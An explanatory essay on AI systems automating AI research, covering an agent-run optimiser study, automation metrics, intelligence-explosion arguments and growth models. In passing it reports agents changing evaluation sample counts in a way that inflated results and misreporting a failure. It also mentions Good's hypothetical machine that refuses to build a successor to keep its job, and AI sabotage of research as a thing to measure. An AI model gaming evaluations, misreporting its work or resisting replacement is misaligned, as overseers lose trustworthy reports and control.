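# Can AI systems conduct research on their own? The argument for an intelligence explosion and the evidence so far

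## What counts as research done by a machine on its own

AI research and development is the work of making better AI systems, which includes coming up with ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now give a growing share to their own language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write both prose and code. The idea that machines might do all of this work is much older. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that OpenAI is aiming for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

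Experts disagree about how close AI is to doing research on its own, and part of the disagreement is about what that means. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop for company researchers, officials and forecasters, found that participants easily talked past each other. "AI does AI research" can mean that a model wrote the code for an experiment, that it carried out a study from start to finish, or that a company no longer needs its research staff.

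### A small study, stage by stage

A machine-learning project has roughly eight stages. Someone chooses a question, reads earlier work, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs experiments, analyses the results, decides what to do next, writes the work up, and checks that it is correct and new. Researchers rarely follow these stages in order. The eight researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results. Thinking of hypotheses seemed to take them little time, but coding and debugging took a lot, even for the senior researchers.

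Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, describe a study small enough to follow in full. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, thousands of times, and an optimiser is the procedure that works out each adjustment. The usual optimiser, AdamW, stores two extra numbers for every parameter, while a newer one, Muon, stores only one. People chose the research question, which was whether the memory Muon saves could be used to improve it. They also supplied working code, a test bed (a small model with 124 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps) and a set of graphics processors.

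From there an agent took over. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and the web. It issues a command, reads the result and issues the next one. A scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it work for hours or days. Here the scaffold was an ordinary coding tool inside a sealed-off workspace, plus ten written rules, a running report and a to-do list that the agent re-read at the start of every session. Each rule exists because something had gone wrong. Earlier agents kept stopping to ask whether they should continue. One ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale", when the cause was a fixable flaw in the code. Another changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its results.

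Muon keeps a running average of recent adjustments and evens it out before applying it, so that no direction dominates. The agent's main idea was to rescale that average first, which makes the evening-out more effective. It tested this and other ideas in more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time, in a session of over twenty hours without human intervention. Rescaling improved results by about 3%. Weight decay, a standard technique missing from the supplied code, improved them by about 2%, and the two together by about 5%. The agent then tried to get the same gain without the extra memory, which it had not been asked to do, and reached 4.8%.

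The agent spent most of those twenty hours waiting for training runs to finish. Thinking faster doesn't make the chips complete a run any sooner. This is why arguments about the pace of AI research so often discuss compute, the computing power used to train and run models and to carry out experiments.

The percentages refer to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A program calculates it without human judgement. Any program or procedure that checks or scores a result automatically is a verifier, and verifiers differ a lot in strength. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks software that checks formal proofs highest, followed by executable tests and physical measurements, with human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion at the bottom. An agent with a quick automatic score needs very little else. In Andrej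 Karpathy's autoresearch program (*karpathy/autoresearch*), an agent edits the training code, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improved, undoes it if not, and repeats. It runs about a hundred experiments a night.

Perplexity scores could not show whether the Muon result was new. The agent searched the literature, found three recent papers with related ideas and implemented two of them for comparison. Zimmer and colleagues still do not claim that the method is original, and they draw no firm conclusion from one model architecture and one dataset. Some research questions are open-ended, such as whether a finding is new, whether it is worth publishing, or why a method fails. They have no fixed score, and the researcher must decide what would count as an answer. In a companion study, the same group gave an agent a faulty technique for shrinking models and told it to find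 out what was wrong. The agent established that the mathematics could not be fixed and produced a different technique that worked better.

How autonomous the Muon study was depends on the scale used. It is at the top of Zimmer and colleagues' five-level scale, but would probably be in the middle of the five-level scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), at "Human-Verified, AI-Executed". Ding and colleagues would presumably call it a closed loop, one level below the top of their scale, but add that an internal score drove it. Such labels are also unreliable. When a second coder reclassified ten of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, using only abstracts, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy in half the cases.

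Research is fully autonomous when an AI system chooses the approach, runs the work, judges the results and reports them without human help along the way. The agent chose its approach, ran everything and wrote its own report, but it judged its results only by what the score measured. King (2026), who built robots that ran their own experiments in natural science, similarly says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist.

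### Speeding up, finishing alone, running everything

People often confuse three claims about AI and research. The weakest is that AI speeds up researchers. The usual measure is uplift, the amount a researcher gets done with AI divided by the amount they get done without it. A stronger claim is that AI can complete a research project unaided. The strongest is that AI can run all AI R&D without people.

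Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up the work, and say they do not separate helping researchers from replacing them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, uses nearly the same phrase for the delegation of research work to AI. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. It is clearer to use "automation" when AI does a task in place of people, and "acceleration" for a rise in the pace of AI progress, expressed as a multiple of the earlier pace. Google DeepMind tracks the two as separate warning levels and, according to FutureSearch, had reached neither as of October 2026.

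AI can speed researchers up a great deal and still be unable to work alone. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2026, illustrates this with farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, and by 100% without people, because nobody would be there to run the machines. The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive.

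The same thing happens inside a research project. One of Owen's interviewees thought that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments would handle 60% of the working week. If that work took no time, a person would still have to do the other 40%, and the project would go two and a half times as fast, even though the model could not finish a project by itself. The 60% is one person's guess, and another interviewee expected the same ability to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Google's code shows a similar gap. AI writes more than 75% of the code that goes into production there, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction.

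In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka lists chores that slow researchers down, such as turning loose instructions into code, monitoring experiments and spotting odd data, and points out that companies can train models on each of them directly. A test of whether models can complete whole projects would miss the resulting speed-up. The title overstates the case a little, because a model that did whole projects well would surely speed up research too. But a poor result on such a test leaves open whether models make researchers faster.

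Automation can also speed up research less than one would expect. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the mental labour. They concluded that compute for experiments would probably still hold progress back. The Muon study had the same problem on a smaller scale, since most of its twenty hours were spent waiting.

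Running all of AI R&D takes more than finishing individual projects. Someone has to decide which projects get the chips, drop the ones that are going nowhere and keep the data centre working. Cotra would count AI R&D as fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and progress slowed by less than 25%. She also names three milestones on the way to and beyond that point. At adequacy, AI systems left alone make some progress, however slow. At parity, losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed up the work. She thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, though she would not have been shocked to be wrong.

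### Sixty tasks, rated one by one

Economists who study automation usually split jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. One of its entries for computer scientists is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for instance, is divided into monitoring training runs, operating the hardware and keeping deployed models available to users, each split further into single tasks.

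Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho rate every task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient, and at 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person still leads. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

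The Muon study would get very uneven ratings on that scale. Writing and running the experiments would get a 5 or close to it. The literature search would get perhaps a 3, since the agent found the rival papers but people still had to work out what was new. Choosing the question would get a 0 or a 1.

AISI reports that agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Automation has gone furthest where there is a way to verify the results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AIs can often complete very large software jobs when the result is easy to check and the job needs few new ideas. Agents do less well on whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*,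 Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a method that people had recently devised.

The ratings are one team's opinion, and Epoch AI publishes them as such. An average over the list would also mislead, because if fifty-nine tasks are rated 5 and one is rated 0, that one task still holds up all the research. The list also describes how people do research today. AI systems may never need to write a memo of key takeaways for one another, and they may improve in ways that no current job description covers.

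### Why AI research and not chemistry

Automating chemistry would produce more molecules and reactions, and automating history would produce more accounts of the past. Automating AI research would produce better AI, which can do more AI research. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought, interviewed in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks that only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest advances today. A company with an AI system of that quality could run thousands or millions of copies.

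There are also practical reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* mentions that the field is lightly regulated, and that AI companies know the work well and own records of it, such as the full history of their code. Toner and colleagues warn that if machines take over the work, people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to its results.

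None of this shows that AI research will lead to runaway self-improvement. The agent in Berlin improved the training of a small model, but this did not make the agent itself better at research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) calls repeated optimisation recursive only when the gains strengthen the system's capacity to make further gains. Some systems have managed that in limited settings, but nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* raises a separate, economic objection. It attributes only 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to R&D spending. This is a reason to doubt that research will be AI's main economic contribution, but it is weaker evidence about how fast AI itself would improve.

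### Which evidence bears on which claim

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and development. Several also measure whether people can still oversee the work.

| Kind of metric | Examples | What it can bear on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments (5) | Scores on research tasks; AI alone against people and mixed teams; compute needed for a given performance | Whether AI can do such tasks unaided; the pace of progress | Real research is longer and vaguer than the tasks, and more compute can pass for better research |
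| Surveys (2) | Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up; AI's part in major decisions | Uplift; how far decisions have moved to AI | Answers are subjective |
| Operations (3) | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI output; attempts by AI to subvert the work | How much of the work AI has taken over, and how well people check it | Working time shifts for other reasons, and hidden sabotage goes uncounted |
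| Organisation (4) | Headcount; uses of compute; share of spending that goes to compute; what AI may do without approval | How near a company is to full automation | Headcount may even rise beforehand, as human work becomes more valuable |

Chan and colleagues want companies to report several of these measures together, because no single one tracks automation closely. Finished papers and discoveries can also help test whether AI can complete a project unaided, but only if the record shows what people contributed, which it often does not. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 21 had at least one point where a person stepped in, and only nine came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Trials that compare researchers with and without AI measure only uplift. Forecasts measure nothing directly, and their reliability depends on the trends they extend.

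All the evidence on full automation is indirect. Records from inside the companies come closest to direct evidence, but the companies decide what to publish. Nobody is likely to run Cotra's experiment of sending the researchers home, either. She expects that no company would bother to hand its research over to AI when AI could only just manage it, so AI may reach that point without anybody noticing.

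## The argument for an intelligence explosion, from Good onwards

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing. His *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM, is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. On the last page, Good considers what would happen after somebody designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps for $100 million. Such a machine could be "put to work designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this ended in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on the machines, so Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

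Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size. The world would then go almost directly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His guess about a critical size has not held up, since language models became useful to researchers well before they could take over the research.

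### The paragraph everybody quotes

The better-known version takes up a single paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
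4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition implies that the machine could design better machines, because a machine that beats people at everything beats them at designing machines. An explosion also requires that someone or something sets the machine to work designing, that its successors are better designers still, and that the improvements don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Good defended very little of this. He did mention a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answered that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit by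 acquiring new equipment.

The proviso about docility applies only to the last step. A disobedient machine could set off the explosion just as well, but people would then still need to invent a way of controlling it. Later writers often leave the proviso out, and some of the best-known discussions end their quotation of Good just before it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

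He also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for this figure, which is important to his argument because it implies that human-level and far-superhuman machines would be close in cost.

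Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he spends most of it on how brains store meaning and recall memories. He theorizes that groups of neurons, and smaller groups within them, fire together and leave traces that make related ideas easier to reach. From this he predicts that the first ultraintelligent machine will probably be a huge artificial neural network that works in parallel, learns partly from reward and punishment, and is good with ordinary language. This is closer to today's AI than most guesses from the period, although Good also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons. He believed such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

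### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that progress would be much faster once intelligence greater than human drove it, and that this progress would include making still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests every idea in the world itself, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he reasoned, would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge saw AI as one of four possible routes to such intelligence. The others were computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their computers, and biological improvements to the brain.

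Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which would put machine intelligence out of reach. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware progress would level off. He expected this to look like both a golden age and an end of progress.

Neither Good nor Vinge wrote out the premises in a form that an opponent could deny one at a time. The philosopher David Chalmers did so in *The Singularity* (2010). He used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

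1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three hold only "absent defeaters", and the time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people make AI, because some methods of producing intelligence can't be extended to produce more of it. Getting better at biological reproduction doesn't make children more intelligent, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. But people can usually improve a learning algorithm and run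 it for longer. Since today's AI systems come from machine learning, the second premise is probably the easiest to accept.

Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write G(x) for the ability of a system x, and G′(x) for the ability of the best system that x could create. The thesis is that whenever a is more able than b,

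G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people can build a system 10% more able than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build one at least 10% more able than itself, and after n generations ability has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ. Ability therefore grows at least a hundredfold within 49 generations. Now suppose the thesis fails and each gain is half the one before, so 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%. Even if the process never stops, no system will be more than about 21% more able than the people who started it.

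Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops systems from using an ability they have. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, or a machine that sees no advantage in creating its own replacement. Diminishing returns don't count, because they would mean that the systems never had the ability. Chalmers thought the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation, or motivation to prevent the explosion. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not attempt one, since a foreign power might then build such systems first. Vinge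 had used the same reasoning to conclude that if the singularity can happen, it will. This conclusion is too strong, because competition makes a ban difficult but not impossible.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turns the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. An AI system could work on making itself better at thinking, then use its improved thinking to make further improvements. Yudkowsky asks how large the returns on this reinvestment are, and whether they last.

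He illustrates the question with a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control, but only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

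Yudkowsky uses k to describe three possible futures for AI, though he doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so w units of work might return only log(w) units of improvement. An investment of 1,000 then returns about 6.9, and reinvesting this raises the return to 6.91. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes on more of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns arrive promptly, because an AI system can rewrite its software or take over more servers without waiting for a new chip factory.

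Yudkowsky thinks the explosion is more likely. His main evidence comes from human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains did not keep getting drastically harder. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI system could. These arguments are a reason to doubt the fizzle, but weak evidence for a particular value of k. Natural selection and engineers search in such different ways that what was easy for one may be hard for the other, and Yudkowsky himself presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

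### A lower trigger

| Source | What would set off the explosion |
|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A machine "good enough" to design a better one |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence in a computer, a network or an enhanced person |
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI+, or possibly a less intelligent system that can improve itself |
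| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Probably much less than a fast, many-copied John von Neumann working on AI |
| The present claim | AI systems that can do AI research without people |

Good's 1959 wording is closer to the present claim than his famous 1965 definition. Yudkowsky calls the 1965 condition sufficient but "far more than necessary". He points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a computer science paper, though only after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. As an upper limit on the ability required, he imagines an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast and in parallel. If that AI could not build something better than itself, he argues, people could not either. At the lower end is a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs. Running one repeatedly on its own code does not cause an explosion. Yudkowsky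 guesses that the threshold lies somewhere between the two. A machine in that range might be excellent at computer science but hopeless at persuading people.

Part of Good's conclusion still holds with the lower trigger. The loop requires only an ability to make systems that have more of that same ability, and Chalmers restates the whole argument using programming ability instead of intelligence. An AI system that can do AI research clearly has an ability of this kind.

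Good's machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, so it could also plan the factories, negotiate for electricity and decide which experiments to run on the available chips. A system that excels only at AI research needs someone else to do those things, so people might be able to slow the process down. Good's machine also started out far above the best human designer. If a system only equals human researchers, a company could still accelerate research by running many fast copies of it, but a runaway process requires a further premise about the returns to research, which Good's definition allowed him to skip.

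It is also less clear that the result would leave people behind in general. Chalmers allows that an explosion in programming ability might not bring the ability to solve scientific or social problems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and rejects the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale. On that view, an excellent system may still fail at tasks that look obvious to people, and success at one type of task does not prove broad ability. Chalmers argues that the AI researcher does not need the other abilities if it can build systems that have them. This seems right, since the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not play chess as well as it did, but somebody would still have to work out how to build each of those systems.

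### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often confuse speed, acceleration and suddenness. Something that doubles every two years is growing fast, and will be about a thousand times larger in twenty years, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Its growth accelerates, in this sense, only if the doublings come closer together. Neither case involves a discontinuity, which is a jump far above the earlier trend.

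The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), notes that most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Even this curve has no jump before the end, so anyone who measured it often enough would see the doublings getting shorter. Growth that follows such a curve also tends to slow before it reaches infinity. A famous 1960 model, fitted to past population growth, predicted an infinite number of people on Earth by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

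Thorstad uses "discontinuity" to mean a break in human history, after which the fate of humanity depends on artificial agents. Smooth growth in ability could cause such a break, without the jump that Good expected from his "critical size". A jump would matter more in practice, because people would get little warning.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether a single AI project could race ahead of everyone else. MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Both took very rapid change seriously, and Hanson has predicted that AI could cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year.

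Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes both a local and a global scenario. In the local one, AI designs differ so much that projects cannot use each other's improvements, the leaders keep their methods secret, and one system crosses the threshold using an algorithm no other project has. A lead of seven days could then become permanent. In the global one, AI systems trade and copy improvements, and no project gets far ahead. Countries work like this today. China, for example, grew faster than Australia because it could import existing knowledge. Early humans, by contrast, pulled away from chimpanzees because useful genes did not cross between the species.

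Yudkowsky leaned towards the local picture, mostly because he expected large returns, and large enough returns would turn even a small lead into a decisive one. But he conceded to Hanson that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code, and this made him take the global picture more seriously. Which picture is right therefore depends partly on the size of the returns and partly on how freely companies share or leak their methods, which is something companies can change.

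Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made the disagreement about suddenness easier to test. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than growth of 3% a year, at which the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought an AI system that is superb at research would probably come after a slightly worse one that people had already put to use. On this view, the large effects of AI begin earlier than they would in a sudden takeoff.

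World output is an awkward measure of progress in AI research, however. A company that kept its best systems for its own research might see them improve steadily for a year while the economy barely changed. Economists would then see a sudden takeoff when the company released the systems, even though the improvement had been gradual.

### Chollet: intelligence needs a setting

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the best-known short attack on the idea in 2017. According to the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He sees a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, other people, tools and a culture, and argues that these surroundings currently limit what people can do more than their brains do. He also argues that civilisation has long been improving itself without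 an intelligence explosion.

Chollet takes some of his evidence from IQ scores. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, he points out that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had an IQ of 124, and that many mediocre scientists have IQs in the same range. Roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and he asks how many of them will solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

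Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) relies on a much larger gap, the one between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees have smaller brains, and no chimpanzee could foresee what people would do to the world. Yudkowsky argues that big differences in cognitive ability go with big differences in the power to shape the environment. The two comparisons are compatible. Luck, colleagues and choice of problem may well matter more than IQ within the narrow range of human scores, even though differences in brains matter enormously across species. Chollet's comparison would apply to a system slightly better than today's researchers, and Yudkowsky's to one far beyond them.

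Chollet's point about surroundings is also a weaker objection to the narrower claim about AI research. An AI system inside an AI company starts with the published literature, the company's code and thousands of chips, so it doesn't have to recreate these resources. But it has to share the chips, so its surroundings could still limit its progress.

Chollet's other main argument is that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and counter-reactions, so in practice they improve linearly or level off. In an AI Podcast interview, he gives science as an example. The number of papers has grown rapidly, but he thinks this measures the resources science consumes, and he sees no comparable growth in results. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) accepts that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential, but argues that progress has sped up greatly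 as more of the economy has come to depend on moving information instead of goods.

The claim that science advances at a constant rate is hard to check, because there is no agreed unit for the significance of a discovery. If it is true, science has needed more and more researchers to keep the same pace. A speed-up would still be possible, because automating research could increase the supply of researchers much faster than universities ever have. The outcome would then depend on whether that supply grew faster than the difficulty of making discoveries.

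### Thorstad: harder ideas and slow components

Thorstad disputes the claim that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond that of people. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Chip density kept doubling for decades, but each doubling took far more research than the last. Replacing the people with machines wouldn't help much, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not the researchers.

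Chalmers had anticipated something like this. He suggested that a 10% rise in ability might well lead to breakthroughs that bring more than 10% at the next step, since a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad convincingly answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers gives a better reply elsewhere, arguing that limited gains in intelligence combined with large gains in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

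Thorstad also accepts that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This concession is important because a sharp rise in the pace of AI progress would not have to last for many orders of magnitude to matter a great deal.

His argument about bottlenecks uses the same arithmetic as the partly automated working week. Speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times as fast, and mines, factories and power stations could plausibly be the slow tenth. Yudkowsky would reply that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium restrained by control rods, looks for ways round its limits and can choose improvements that need no new factory. That reply depends on whether there are enough such improvements, and the early ones may be the easiest. But even ten times the present pace would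 be an enormous acceleration, so bottlenecks of this kind are a strong objection to endless growth and a much weaker one to the narrower claim.

The two sides partly agree about physical limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or materials, but doubts that the human brain is anywhere near the limit of what physics allows.

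The remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance, according to research Thorstad cites on chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's fizzle, and Yudkowsky himself lists the chess result, along with the fact that chess software has improved much faster than the hardware. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. The useful measure for an intelligence explosion would be how much faster a better system can produce the next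 one, which chess ratings don't measure.

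## Growth models of AI that improves AI

A better AI system could produce the next one faster, and how much faster depends on the returns to research. Economists model those returns with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Several groups have since applied it to AI. Much of the disagreement is then about the value of r, which measures how much progress each increase in research effort produces.

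### The equation

Let A stand for the level of AI software. The usual measure is efficiency, so if a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. Let R stand for research effort, for example the number of researchers. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them try the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as the software gets better, as in Thorstad's analogy of the overfished pond.

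Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c R^λ A^(−β). This rate stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort therefore allows λ/β doublings of A before growth falls back to its old pace. The ratio λ/β is called r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that r is often much easier to estimate than λ or β. If research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort.

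Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. With R replaced by A, and a new constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of the software then doubles the AI workforce, which more than makes up for the added difficulty of the next doubling. If r is below 1, the larger workforce doesn't fully make up for that difficulty, and growth slows. The threshold for Yudkowsky's k is also 1.

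### What different values of r imply

If λ is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times the last | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 1 | Same as the last | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice the last | 12 months | About 510 years |

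At r = 2, the waiting times shrink so fast that they have a finite sum. Six months plus 4.2 plus 3 plus 2.1 and so on comes to about 20.5 months, by which time A would have doubled infinitely many times. This can't happen, because training a model of a given ability must take some minimum amount of computation. Efficiency therefore has an upper limit, and parts of the system may reach their own limits early. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of low-level chip code that is already 50% efficient, so it can improve by at most a factor of two.

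A limit would end the explosion, but it wouldn't necessarily make it slow. At r = 2, the first ten doublings, which together make the software a thousand times more efficient, take 19.8 of the 20.5 months. If the limit were at a thousandfold, software would reach it near the end of that period. The distance between software and its limit therefore affects the size of an explosion more than its speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models this distance, along with the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

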